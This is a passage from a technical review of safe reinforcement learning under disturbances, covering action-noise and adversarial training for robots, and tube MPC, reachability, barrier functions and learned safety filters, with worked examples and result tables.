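where μ is a step size and a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, random or not. Q-learning replaces Q(x′, a′) with the highest value available in x′, $\max_b Q(x',b)$.

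A random action sends the agent over the edge on 2.5% of steps beside the cliff, which loses an average of 2.5 points per step. Crossing ten such squares loses about 25 points, while the detour loses only 4. Q-learning's estimates, unlike SARSA's, leave out the penalty for these falls, so its agent sometimes fell and earned less during training.

The edge route is the right choice if the agent stops acting at random after training and nothing else disturbs it. If a faulty motor still sometimes moves it the wrong way, the detour is far better. But SARSA learns the detour only while the agent takes random actions. If the engineer gradually reduces the share of random actions to zero, both rules converge on the edge route.

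Q-learning ignores the random actions because the program records them as the agent's own choices. If a gust sometimes moves the agent down when it chooses "right", and the program still records "right", Q-learning learns that "right" is sometimes fatal beside the cliff, so it learns the detour too. The same applies to DDPG and similar algorithms, whose critic also assumes undisturbed later actions. Added noise only helps the controller explore if the program stores the executed action, but it becomes part of the dynamics that the controller has to withstand if the program stores the command. Anyone who trains with action noise should check which one the program stores.

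A learning rule can also include an expected rate of disturbance. *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019) does this for attacks on the agent. In one experiment, its algorithms used an assumed attack rate of 10% of steps, but the actual rate differed. On the cliff task they did about as well as SARSA, whose results were less stable, and on a second navigation task they beat all the baselines. So the assumed rate can be useful without being exactly right.

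### Robots trained with noise and tested with new masses

*Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2025) tests whether disturbing a robot's actions during training prepares it for different physics. The robot has throttle and steering controls and should avoid hazards as it drives around an area. The first task has one hazard in the centre, the second has five that change location every epoch, and the third has eight hazards and eight movable obstacles.

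The robot had no goal in this stage of training, but it earned a reward for the distance it moved, because otherwise it could satisfy the constraint by doing nothing. The constraint limited the expected safety cost to 5 in the first task, 8 in the second and 25 in the third.

One group of controllers trained with Gaussian noise blended into each action, with a mixing weight β between 0.06 and 0.35. A second group trained with the same weights against an adversary, as in the blending game of Tessler and colleagues, except that the adversary tried to raise the safety cost instead of lowering the return. A third group trained with an entropy bonus.

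Zubia and colleagues then varied the robot's mass and friction from 0.5 to 1.5 times their training values, using eight values of each, and measured the expected cost at all 64 combinations. The table gives each controller's highest expected cost.

| β | Task 1, noise | Task 1, adversary | Task 2, noise | Task 2, adversary | Task 3, noise | Task 3, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805 | 805 | 863 | 863 | 537 | 537 |
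| 0.06 | 843 | 880 | 353 | 770 | 635 | 220 |
| 0.12 | 874 | 840 | 843 | 627 | 89.7 | 338 |
| 0.17 | 781 | 484 | 693 | 714 | 725 | 166 |
| 0.23 | 2.3 | 791 | 91.3 | 773 | 286 | 460 |
| 0.29 | 3.2 | 38.5 | 95.7 | 234 | 859 | 700 |
| 0.35 | 134.5 | 743 | 272 | 211 | 834 | 255 |

The best result in the first task came from random noise with β = 0.23, which cut the worst-case cost from 805 to 2.3, well within the budget of 5. But only two of the 36 disturbed controllers stayed within budget at every mass and friction, both in that task. In the other two tasks, every controller exceeded the budget even on average over the 64 combinations. The drop from 537 to 89.7 in the third task is large, but 89.7 is still more than three times that task's budget.

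No value of β was consistently best either. In the first task, the cost rose again to 134.5 at β = 0.35. In the third, β = 0.12 gave the lowest cost and β = 0.29 the highest.

#### One batch of controllers

Zubia and colleagues warn that these costs can't show which value of β is best, because they come from one batch of controllers. As with seeds on the pendulum, another training run with the same β might produce a very different controller. The cost of each controller is measured quite accurately, though, so the costs can show that one particular controller is more robust than another.

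The table is also fairly weak evidence that disturbances help at all. The undisturbed controller had a higher worst-case cost than most of the others in each task, but there is only one such controller per task, and all twelve comparisons in that task depend on it. Among the 13 controllers in each task, its worst-case cost was the fifth-highest in the first task, the highest in the second and the sixth-highest in the third. If disturbances made no difference, these ranks would still add up to 12 or less about 10% of the time.

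*Robustifying RL Agents for Safe Transfer through Action Disturbances* (Zubia, Simão and Jansen, 2024) is an earlier version of the study and has the same cost tables, so it doesn't provide a second set of cost results.

#### Two different results for zero noise

The worst-case costs in the entropy table's zero row are 147, 669 and 893, compared with 805, 863 and 537 in the zero row above. The two rows should match if they describe the same controller.

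The likely reason is that the groups used different algorithms. The README for the code of *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* lists versions of DDPG for the noise and adversary groups, and SAC with a Lagrangian penalty for the entropy group. When both weights are zero, the comparison is therefore between two separately trained algorithms.

This changes how to read the entropy results. In the first task, the controller with an entropy weight of 0.001 had a worst-case cost of 594, which is much worse than the relevant baseline of 147, although lower than 805. The gap between the two zero rows also shows how much the cost can change without any deliberate disturbance in training.

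#### The controllers as teachers

Zubia and colleagues mainly wanted these controllers to guide a second controller, the student, as it learns to reach a goal in the new environment. The student acts until it incurs a safety cost, then the guide takes over. The researchers compared the student's cost in its first epoch with that of a student learning from scratch.

In one demonstration in the second task, the robot had 1.5 times its original mass and half its original friction. With a guide trained at β = 0.29, the student was safe almost from the start. But a robust guide did not always help the student. In the first task, the β = 0.29 guide had a worst-case cost of only 3.2 on its own, yet when it guided a student with a random policy, the student's worst-case cost was nearly three times as high as when learning from scratch.

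A plausible explanation is that the student leads the guide into states that the guide would never have reached by itself. A controller that is robust along its usual path can still recover badly from states outside it. The pendulum's noise test doesn't check recovery from such states either.

### Why the entropy results differ

At entropy weights of 0.1 or more, the robots failed to learn a proper policy, presumably because they acted too randomly. The cost tables include only weights of 0 and 0.001. In the first task, raising the weight from 0 to 0.001 increased the worst-case cost from 147 to 594, but the average cost rose only from 9.7 to 13.2. At the higher weight, one combination of mass and friction accounts for about 70% of the total cost over all 64 combinations. In the other two tasks, both the worst-case and average costs fell.

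On the pendulum and the hopper, by contrast, temperatures far above 0.1 greatly improved the success rate. The most important difference may be the size of the rewards. Zubia and colleagues' robots earned slightly less than 20 points over an epoch of 2,000 steps, or about 0.01 per step. With two controls that each run from −1 to 1, the entropy is at most ln 4 = 1.39, so a temperature of 0.1 adds up to 0.14 per step for acting at random, about 14 times the reward for moving.

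The hopper earns about 2 points per step if it hops at 1 metre per second. Its three controls allow an entropy of up to ln 8 = 2.08, so a temperature of 0.8 gives an entropy bonus of up to 1.7 per step, slightly less than the task reward. By this rough measure, the equivalent temperature for Zubia and colleagues' robots would be about 0.006. Their cost tables include a low temperature but omit this range and the high temperatures.

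The constraints also differ in whether a violation ends the episode. A fall ends a pendulum or hopper episode, so the agent stops receiving the entropy bonus, while the driving robot can enter a hazard, receive a penalty and continue with its full choice of actions. Only the penalty's Lagrangian weight λ discourages entering the hazard, and its learning rate was very small (5 × 10⁻⁷). A high enough temperature can outweigh any fixed penalty, and it may also outweigh one that rises too slowly.

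The two studies also used different disturbances. Massiani and colleagues added random errors to the actions of the policy's mode, while Zubia and colleagues changed the robot's mass and friction for the whole run. Massiani and colleagues' result is also much stronger statistically because they had 25 training runs per temperature. The driving experiment is therefore a good reason not to copy a temperature from one task to another, but it barely tests whether a well-chosen entropy bonus creates a safety margin.

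### From action noise to changed dynamics

Zubia and colleagues prove that a controller stays within its budget in an environment with new physics if it does so under all dynamics within a distance δ of those in training, and δ is large enough to cover the new dynamics. The two environments must have the same actions, and the new environment's budget must be at least as large as the one in training. The robot's observations must also contain everything that affects the safety cost.

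The theorem does not link δ to the noise weight β. The paper notes that a bound relating the two is available only in specific cases, so it measures the effect instead.

#### When a heavier rod amounts to an action error

The pendulum is one such case. With a rod of mass m, the motor term in its equation is 3u/m instead of 3u. If the rod is 50% heavier than in training, a command of u has the same effect as 2u/3 would in training. The change is exactly equivalent to an action error of −u/3, at most 0.67 in size.

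Uniform noise with ε = 0.67 covers each of these errors individually. But the heavier rod weakens every correction, while random noise is as likely to strengthen a correction as to weaken it. The chance that random noise weakens the correction on 20 steps in a row is about one in a million. Training with random noise of the right size may therefore do little to prepare the controller for a heavier rod.

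Suppose the controller has learned to hold the original rod at 18 degrees. That takes a torque of 1.55 and leaves 0.45 for corrections, which may be enough against weak random noise. The motor can't hold the heavier rod still beyond 15.5 degrees, so the controller will drop it. An adversary that can subtract a third of every command would expose this problem in training.

Sensor errors can also be converted into action errors. If the controller reads the state as x + Δ, it commands π(x + Δ) instead of π(x). For example, if it changes the torque by 10 for each radian of lean, an error of 3 degrees in the measured angle changes the torque by 0.52. A controller that reacts twice as strongly makes twice the action error from the same sensor error, so two controllers that tolerate the same action noise can tolerate very different amounts of sensor noise.

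Other disturbances have no equivalent action error. Control engineers call a disturbance *matched* if the actuator could have produced the same effect. Any torque on the pendulum is matched, because the motor acts at the pivot. A tap on the top of a pole mounted on a motor-driven cart is not matched, because the motor can only push the cart, so no noise on the motor's commands can reproduce the tap exactly.

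#### What the cart-pole tests found

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) compared disturbances to the actions, the observations and the dynamics. They trained four kinds of controller to balance a pole on a cart. Two used the standard algorithms PPO and SAC. The other two used RARL, which trains against one adversary, and RAP, which trains against a population of them. None of the four was trained with any of the test disturbances.

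Overall, the controllers tolerated disturbances to the actions better than those to the observations or the dynamics. But the result depended heavily on the form of the disturbance:

- With white noise, all four controllers coped well when it affected the actions or the observations, but their scores fell steadily when it pushed the top of the pole.
- With a short impulse, even very large errors in the observations hardly mattered, while a large enough push on the cart or pole made the controllers fail.
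- With a repeating sawtooth wave, PPO coped well with disturbed actions, but no controller coped with disturbed observations.

Tolerance of action noise therefore poorly predicted tolerance of the other disturbances. Calling controllers "more robust" to one kind of disturbance than another also requires care, because a force in newtons and a sensor error in metres or radians have no common scale.

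The adversarially trained controllers did no better overall than PPO and SAC, but the study compared returns and did not measure constraint violations. Glossop (2022), in *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, explains that the study's score is an average per step, so a controller that fails quickly can score higher than one that survives. For example, a controller that keeps the pole almost perfectly centred for 20 steps and then drops it might score 0.9, while one that holds it slightly off-centre for all 250 steps scores 0.6, even though a safety test would rank the second controller higher.

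More recent results are mixed. In the first driving task, robots trained with disturbed actions could also tolerate new masses and frictions, and Zubia and colleagues chose to disturb actions because this worked best in their preliminary tests. In the CORE-RL experiment, however, uniform noise in the actions barely changed the failure rate, while the same level of noise in the state more than doubled it. An engineer who expects sensor errors or a different payload should test for them separately.

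### Retraining at each noise level

*SafeExplorer* retrained its simulated two-legged runner from scratch at each noise strength. The table gives averages over ten training runs, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Gaussian noise σ | Final reward | Falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,609 (1,062) | 164 (211) |
| 0.05 | 4,212 (587) | 182 (267) |
| 0.10 | 2,813 (981) | 388 (329) |
| 0.20 | 1,863 (542) | 1,659 (1,807) |

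The falls are a running total over eight million training steps, including those from early in training when the controller was still poor.

The experiment therefore estimates how many falls to expect while training on a real machine with actuators this noisy. At σ = 0.10, the loss of reward is clear, at nearly four standard errors, but the increase in falls is less certain, at just under two standard errors. Neither figure measures how a finished controller would behave if its motor became noisier.

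The possible tests form a grid with a row for each noise strength in training and a column for each strength in the test. Retraining at every level fills in the diagonal, where the two strengths match. Massiani and colleagues filled in the row for zero training noise, at each of several temperatures. For a controller trained at σ = 0.05, the cells to the right of the diagonal show how it performs under stronger noise. Results can be good on the diagonal and poor in those cells, because each controller has adapted only to the noise it was trained with.

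Glossop and colleagues filled in such grids with the returns of PPO and RAP on the cart-pole. Controllers trained without noise usually did best, even when the test noise was strong. Training with action noise brought no obvious benefit, and training with observation noise reduced the return almost to zero. Training with noisy dynamics helped slightly when the test noise was also strong, but the returns remained low.

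They also trained PPO for up to two million steps with disturbed dynamics to check whether the noisy conditions simply required longer training, but the results for the noise-trained controllers got worse. This evidence comes from one simple task, but it shows that adding noise to training is not a reliable remedy. If the controller no longer learns the task properly, it may fail more often at every noise strength.

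For a safety test, each cell of the grid should contain a failure rate from several training runs. An engineer can then choose the training noise that meets the failure limit at the required test strength, and check the column with no disturbance for lost performance.

### Adversaries that target the constraint

Random noise rarely produces the worst sequence of errors, so training against an adversary should help when that sequence matters. But the attacks by Liu and colleagues showed that the adversary has to target the constraint rather than the return.

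*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment* (2021), an early example of adversarial training for changed physics, added an adversary to SAC. It found that a simple linear adversary could work better than one that uses the controller's gradients to find the most harmful change. But its comparisons, too, measured return as the robot's mass changed.

Zubia and colleagues trained a controller against an adversary that targeted the safety cost, but this had no clear advantage over training with random noise. At equal β, the noise-trained controller had the lower worst-case cost in ten of the 18 comparisons. The test used robots with different masses and frictions, without an adversary.

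Results differ greatly when the test includes a capable attacker. *TCRL* (2026) trained simulated ball-shaped robots and then attacked their observations with errors that build on each other over time. The table gives averages over ten seeds and 50 episodes, with standard deviations in parentheses.

| Training method | Reward under attack | Safety cost under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 631 (234) | 75.4 (6.7) |
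| Random disturbance | 600 (170) | 72.8 (8.0) |
| Earlier adversarial method | 522 (375) | 25.3 (27.7) |
| TCRL | 709 (254) | 3.8 (6.5) |

Training with random disturbances barely reduced the cost. The earlier adversarial method cut it by about two-thirds, but the standard deviation was larger than the average, so some results were much worse than others. TCRL had the lowest cost without losing reward.

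TCRL doesn't train a separate attacker for its safety estimate. Its critic estimates the cost of an action on the assumption that the worst possible action follows:

$$Q_c(x,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[c(x,a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(x')} Q_c(x',a')\Big].$$

Ω(x′) is the set of actions that an attacker could cause by disturbing the observation of x′. The training target printed in the paper has a minimum in place of the maximum, which would give the best case, so this is worth checking before implementing the method. The method also makes the rewards harder for an attacker to predict.

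The same idea would suit bounded action noise. Ω(x′) would then contain every action within ε of the controller's command, and the critic would learn the cost of the worst sequence of motor errors. TCRL's experiments disturbed only observations, so they don't show how well this would work.

#### Randomizing the simulator

If the main concern is that the simulator has the wrong mass or friction, an engineer can vary these values directly instead of imitating the error with action noise. *Domain randomization* trains one controller on many versions of the simulator with different physical properties. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes domain randomization as practical but prone to unsafe behaviour, and methods with proven safety as difficult to scale.

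Averaging over simulators can be unsafe partly because the average can hide a dangerous one. If nine simulators have a cost of 0 and the tenth has a cost of 30, the average is 3, which satisfies a budget of 5. SPiDR instead builds uncertainty about the dynamics into the safety constraint and has a proof of safe transfer. In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) also seek guarantees of performance and safety under general disturbances to the environment, not just errors in the actions.

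#### How strong the adversary should be

Training against an adversary of one strength doesn't necessarily leave a margin against a stronger one. On the pendulum, a constant outward error of 0.5 reduces the largest lean the motor can hold to 17.5 degrees. Because the reward favours leaning, training against errors of up to 0.5 favours a controller that leans as close to that limit as it safely can. If the error then rises to 1, the limit drops to 11.5 degrees and a rod leaning near 17.5 degrees falls.

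An engineer who needs the constraint to hold against every error up to ε = 1 should train against an adversary at least that strong. But no controller can succeed against an adversary as strong as the motor, and even a weaker one may make the task too hard to learn. Starting with a weak adversary and strengthening it in stages would help show the strength at which training begins to fail.

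## Safety margins and filters built for a stated disturbance

Training a controller against a disturbance may or may not leave a safety margin, and engineers find out only by testing. Control engineers often start instead by stating the largest disturbance the system must withstand, then design a controller that provably satisfies the constraint for disturbances up to that size. The proofs depend on a model of the system and don't cover disturbances above the stated bound, so the controller's behavior under stronger noise still matters.

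### A position that must stay at or below 10

Suppose a position x changes at each step by a command u, at most 1 in size, plus a disturbance d:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t + d_t, \qquad |u_t| \le 1, \qquad x_t \le 10.$$

An engineer who expects disturbances of up to 0.2 can make the controller choose u so that x + u is at most 9.8. The disturbance can then push the position no further than 10.

If the disturbance is 0.5, the position can reach 10.3. This violates the constraint by 0.3, but the controller can aim for 9.8 again at the next step. It can recover this way as long as the disturbance is at most 1. At exactly 1, the position can reach 10.8, and a full command of −1 is just enough to aim for 9.8 again. A constant upward disturbance of 1.1 exceeds the full command by 0.1 at every step, so the position rises without limit.

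A noise test that only counts violations would start to record them at noise levels just above 0.2, and it would count a position of 10.01 the same as a runaway. Recording the largest overshoot as well would distinguish the two.

Aiming at 9.0 instead would guarantee that the constraint holds for every disturbance up to 1, the most any controller could withstand here. But the controller would then always operate 0.8 further from the limit, even when nothing disturbs it.

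### Planning with tighter limits

*Model predictive control* uses a model to plan several commands ahead, carries out the first one and then plans again. *Constraint tightening* makes the plan obey stricter limits than the real ones, so that the real system stays within its limits despite the disturbance. (The "soft constraint tightening" that Massiani and colleagues conjecture for the entropy bonus takes its name from this technique.)

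The limits depend on whether the plan allows for later corrections. If the controller carried out its planned commands regardless of errors, the errors could add up, so the planned position would have to stay below 9.8 after one step, 9.6 after two and 6 after twenty. If the controller instead corrects each error on the next step, the error never exceeds 0.2 and the limit stays at 9.8. These corrections can use up to 0.2 of the command, so the plan can use only 0.8.

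Chisci, Rossiter and Zappa (2001), in *Systems with persistent disturbances*, showed that suitable restrictions of this kind guarantee the constraints for every permitted disturbance, provided that the starting state is feasible. Raković and Mayne (2005), in *A Simple Tube Controller for Efficient Robust Model Predictive Control*, describe the possible errors as a set R around the planned state. They choose R so that, if the error is in R now, some correction keeps it there under every permitted disturbance. The real state therefore always stays inside a "tube" around the plan. With X and U as the permitted states and commands, the plan has to obey

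$$z_t \in X \ominus R, \qquad v_t \in U \ominus U_R.$$

Here z is the planned state, v is the planned command and $U_R$ is the set of corrections. The symbol ⊖ means that a planned value is allowed only if it stays within the real limits after any possible error or correction.

The loss of performance can be large. In Raković and Mayne's example, a disturbance can change an object's position and speed by up to 0.5 each per step. The limits are 1.85 for position, 2 for speed and 2.4 for the size of the command. Their published correction matrix implies errors of up to 0.925 in position and 1.0 in speed, and corrections of up to 0.88. The plan must therefore keep position and speed below half of their real limits, and it can use only 63% of the command range.

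The tube can also start narrow and grow along the plan. *Region of Attraction Estimation for Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2026) does this for a pendulum on two wheels. At each step, the tube's size is 0.815 times its previous size plus the largest one-step error. It levels off at 5.4 times that error and gets 90% of the way there in about 11 steps. However, the inequality printed in the paper applies the 0.815 factor to the square of the error, not the error itself. The error could then shrink to only 0.90 times its previous size at each step, and the tube would level off at 10.3 times the largest one-step error. Anyone reusing the design should check which version holds.

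The bound on the disturbance can vary with the state and command. *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems* (2019) calculates the tube's size during planning from the planned states and commands, so the tube needs to be wide only where the disturbance could be large.

A stronger disturbance than planned can also cause the planning software to fail. Suppose the position reaches 10.3. A command of −0.5 would bring the aim back to 9.8, but Raković and Mayne's optimisation has no solution at 10.3, because it requires the current state to lie inside a tube that respects the real limit. The program therefore needs a fallback, such as the strongest command back towards safety. A noise test should include this fallback, because it may determine what happens under the strongest noise.

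### Noise without a maximum

These guarantees assume a bounded disturbance, so they don't apply to Gaussian noise. Suppose the controller aims at 9.8 on every step and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The limit of 10 is then two standard deviations away, so the position exceeds it on 2.3% of steps. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one violation is about 90%. If the standard deviation is 0.2, the position exceeds the limit on 16% of steps.

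To keep the chance of any violation over 100 steps at 1%, the controller has to aim about 3.7 standard deviations of the planned noise below the limit. For a limit of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the target is 9.63. If the standard deviation doubles and the target stays the same, 96% of 100-step runs contain a violation.

Predictive controllers can also use probability to tighten their limits. According to *Constraint-Tightening and Stability in Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2015), earlier methods kept later plans feasible by treating one disturbance in each prediction as random and all the others as worst-case. The paper's method is less conservative because it adds a constraint only to the first step of the plan.

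### A game against the disturbance

*Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* works out which states are safe by treating control as a game. The controller tries to stay out of the failure set, and the disturbance tries to force the system in. Let g(x) be the distance to the failure set, negative inside it. For a system f that moves in steps, the safety value V satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\Big\{g(x),\; \max_u \min_d V\big(f(x,u,d)\big)\Big\}.$$

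V(x) is the smallest distance from failure the system reaches when the controller and the disturbance are both optimal. States with V(x) above zero form a viability kernel for the stated disturbance. In the position example, the kernel contains every position up to 10 if the disturbance is at most 1, but is empty if the disturbance can be larger.

The pendulum's kernel shrinks more gradually. Without a disturbance, the motor can recover a rod that passes the upright position at up to 1.7 radians per second. The pendulum equations imply that this limit drops to about 1.3 if the disturbance always pushes outwards with a torque of 0.5, and to about 0.85 if the torque is 1.

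In this game, the disturbance can depend on the current command but not on later ones. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) points out that this advantage makes the resulting definition of safety conservative. Random noise doesn't depend on the command at all, so a system may stay safe for a long time from a state that the game classifies as lost.

A safety analysis also has to check the whole period, because a system could enter the failure set and leave again before the final time. It therefore needs what *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) calls a *reachable tube*, which contains the states that lead to a target at any time during the period, rather than a *reachable set*, which contains only those that lead to it at exactly the final time.

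The main obstacle is the number of state variables. With 100 grid values for each variable, the pendulum needs 10,000 grid points, but a drone with 12 variables needs 10²⁴. Researchers therefore train neural networks to approximate V. Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a discounted version of the equation for this purpose:

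$$V(x) = (1-\gamma)\,g(x) + \gamma \min\Big\{g(x),\; \max_u \min_d \mathbb{E}\big[V(x')\big]\Big\}.$$

Discounting makes the learning converge, but it can hide a distant failure. If g is 1 until an unavoidable failure and −1 from then on, V is $1 - 2\gamma^n$ with n steps left. At γ = 0.99, V is positive when the failure is 69 or more steps away, so the state looks safe even though failure is unavoidable. V can therefore be interpreted as a safety boundary only as γ approaches 1.

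### Barrier functions and overshoot

A *control barrier function* h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the position example, h = 10 − x. The controller keeps the system safe by limiting how fast h falls:

$$\dot h(x) \ge -k\,h(x).$$

The system must approach the edge more slowly as it gets closer, so that it never crosses. If the edge is at 10 and the position x changes continuously at rate u, this means keeping u at or below k(10 − x). A larger k lets the controller move quickly for longer but requires it to brake harder near the edge.

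Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, studied what happens when the system receives the command plus a disturbance. They call a set *input-to-state safe* if the system stays within a slightly larger set,

$$\{x : h(x) + m(\bar d) \ge 0\},$$

where $\bar d$ is the largest disturbance and m is a function that increases from zero. For the position example, m is $\bar d/k$. A disturbance of 0.5 can therefore carry the position to 10.5 if k = 1, but only to 10.1 if k = 5. The original constraint can still break, so an engineer who needs it to hold has to place the barrier further in. With k = 1 and the barrier at 9.8, the highest positions are again 10 for a disturbance of 0.2 and 10.3 for 0.5.

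This kind of result is useful for a noise test because it predicts how the overshoot should grow with noise strength. If the measured overshoot exceeds the prediction, either the model is wrong or the actuator can't deliver the commands assumed in the proof.

Kolathaya and Ames give an example where a small disturbance ruins a safe controller. The system is

$$\dot x = -x + x^2 u,$$

and x must stay at or below 2. Without a disturbance, u = 0 is safe because x simply decays. But with a constant disturbance of 1, a system that starts at 2 moves away from the safe set and reaches infinity after 0.69 time units. Their remedy is the command u = −x², which pushes back harder as x grows. They prove that x then stays at or below $2 + \bar d^{\,2}/4$ if it starts there, which is 2.25 for a disturbance of 1.

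That bound is very conservative. When x = 2, the new command makes x change at a rate of −18 + 4d, so x can't cross 2 unless the disturbance d exceeds 4.5. The original controller tolerates only 0.5. The improvement requires a command of −4 at the edge of the safe set, which a real machine with a weak motor may not be able to produce.

Later papers applied the same idea to road vehicles (*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, 2022) and humanoid robots (*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, 2026).

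### Testing a learned filter

Any of these methods can serve as a safety filter for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the position example, the filter would replace the policy's command u with 9.8 − x whenever u exceeds that value, so it would intervene only near the limit. Rao and colleagues warn that a policy trained without regard to safety may keep issuing commands that the filter must override, which makes the system jitter near the boundary.

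*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, by Ju, Peters and Arenz, tests a learned filter on a simulated four-legged robot. A safety critic estimates the probability that the robot will stay up for a fixed number of steps. If a command would lower this estimate too quickly, the filter changes the command by roughly the smallest amount that prevents that. The paper recommends looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, although its table of settings lists 5 steps.

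The filter averages the more pessimistic estimates from five critics but relaxes its requirement when the critics disagree. These two effects work against each other in unfamiliar states.

The researchers trained the robot on flat ground with random variations in its physics. They tested it with large Gaussian action noise that occurred more and more often, on both flat and uneven ground. Without a filter, the success rate collapsed even when the noise was infrequent. A learned barrier with only one-step lookahead did much better, and the new filter did best. The paper shows these success rates only as curves, so they are hard to compare with a specific failure limit.

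Ju and colleagues imply but don't state that this noise enters before the filter, so the test doesn't show what happens when the motors are inaccurate.

The test with external pushes is more informative about that. The pushes change the robot's speeds and joint positions directly, so the filter can respond only afterwards. The pushes were also twice as strong as in training. Success fell more gradually as they became more frequent, and the new filter again did best.

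An early warning was also more useful against pushes than against action noise. On flat ground with pushes, the critic predicted failures about 30 steps ahead, compared with 12 for an earlier fall detector called SafeFall. Filters based on the two did about equally well under action noise, but the one based on the new critic did better under pushes, probably because a filter can cancel a bad command at once, while a robot needs time to recover from a push.

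### Overrides that increase with the disturbance

Haroon and colleagues used a conventional backup controller instead of a learned critic. Their override uses a simplified linear model to predict the pendulum's angle at the next decision. The backup takes over if the predicted angle exceeds a threshold set 1.9 degrees below the angle at which the backup would need full torque.

The learned policy also chooses how long to wait between commands, up to 0.4 seconds. The table gives averages over 100 episodes for one trained policy, with disturbances applied directly to the pendulum.

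| Disturbance torque | Steps with an override | Average time between commands |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04% | 0.389 s |
| Constant, 0.2 | 26% | 0.249 s |
| Constant, 0.5 | 89% | 0.079 s |
| Oscillating, 0.3 at 1 Hz | 5% | 0.333 s |
| Oscillating, 0.5 at 2 Hz | 77% | 0.108 s |
| Occasional pushes, 1.0 | 42% | 0.242 s |

Every episode ended safely, but at a constant torque of 0.5 the backup acted so often that the test mostly measures the backup controller.

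The proof covers much less than these results. It shows that the backup moves a linear model of the pendulum towards upright, in the sense of reducing an energy-like quantity, as long as the motor has torque to spare. It includes no disturbance, and Haroon and colleagues note that it doesn't by itself apply to the real, nonlinear pendulum or guarantee that the angle stays below the threshold. The evidence for safety under disturbance therefore comes from the episodes alone, and 100 successes for each disturbance rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

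Training can reduce the need for overrides. With a rod 30% lighter than in training, the override acted on 30% of steps. After the researchers trained the policy on randomly varied masses, the override no longer acted with the lighter rod.

### Learning the bound during operation

A fixed worst-case bound on disturbances can make a filter reject most of a policy's proposed actions. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a small real drone through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air reflected from the walls increasingly disturbed it. Their system predicts the mean and standard deviation of upcoming disturbances from recent flight data, and uses the mean plus or minus three standard deviations as the bound.

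The filter then calculates every state that the drone could reach within that bound. It accepts an action only if none of these states touches an obstacle and the drone could return to its current state. Otherwise, a conventional controller takes over. In the canyon, the filter accepted an average of 25% of the policy's actions with a fixed worst-case bound and 63% with the learned bound.

Accepting more actions gives the policy more experience to learn from, but it doesn't show that the drone was equally safe. The drone made only five flights with each bound, far too few to compare crash rates. A bound of three standard deviations also excludes about one Gaussian error in 370. At the drone's 50 steps per second, that is one about every seven seconds in each direction of motion, though a single larger error need not cause a crash.

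A learned bound also depends on future disturbances resembling recent ones. Suppose the disturbances in the position example have recently averaged 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The upper bound is then 0.25, so the controller can aim at 9.75 instead of the 9.0 it would need for a worst case of 1. A sudden gust of 0.5 would carry it to 10.25. Hadjiloizou and colleagues similarly warn that their drone system doesn't support abrupt disturbances, such as a person pushing the drone in flight.

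A safety guarantee should account for the chance that the disturbance bound is wrong. *Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) estimates both the distribution and the range of the disturbance from data. If each estimate has a 1% chance of being inadequate, the probability that the controller can always find a valid plan is at least 98%.

### Comparison with training-based methods

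| Approach | Guarantee | What it needs | How it can lose performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint tightening | No violation within the stated bound | A model, a bound and fast optimisation | The plan gives up part of the state and command range |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | No violation within the bound, from every state where this is possible | A model, a bound and few state variables | The controller prepares for the worst direction at every moment |
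| Barrier function with input-to-state safety | Limited overshoot for a limited disturbance | A model, a suitable barrier and a strong enough actuator | The controller may correct more than necessary |
| Learned safety filter | Usually none | Examples of failure | The filter may reject harmless actions |
| Penalties, entropy or disturbances in training | Usually none under stronger noise | A simulator or safe place to fail | The policy may become too cautious or stop doing the task |

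The guarantees in the first three rows depend on the accuracy of the model and the disturbance bound. A trained controller needs neither, so engineers use reinforcement learning for systems such as walking robots, where both are hard to obtain. However, a trained controller's safety margin is unknown until someone measures it.

Some recent methods try to learn the task and the safety limit together. Rao and colleagues train a single policy whose task value can't exceed its safety value by much, so the policy gains little from pursuing reward close to failure. They prove convergence for systems with finitely many states and actions. With neural networks, they report "near-zero" violations under adversarial disturbances, which is a good result but doesn't meet the strict requirement of never failing.

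Haroon and colleagues also compared their override with a Lagrangian penalty for the same predicted violations. On the simpler systems, the policies trained with the penalty had violation rates of up to 35% at their best checkpoint. But on a simulated drone with 12 state variables, a SAC policy with the penalty had no violations and performed as well as the policy with the override. The researchers credit SAC's entropy bonus with keeping the policy away from the constraint, as would follow from Massiani and colleagues' argument, but they did not test this by training a version without the bonus. The proof for the backup controller does not hold on that drone, because the time between commands is too long.

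An engineer with a rough model can combine the approaches by training a cautious policy and adding a filter designed for disturbances up to a stated bound. The noise test should then add noise after the filter, at strengths below and above that bound, and run the policy with and without the filter. If the policy alone often fails below the bound, safety depends almost entirely on the filter and its model.
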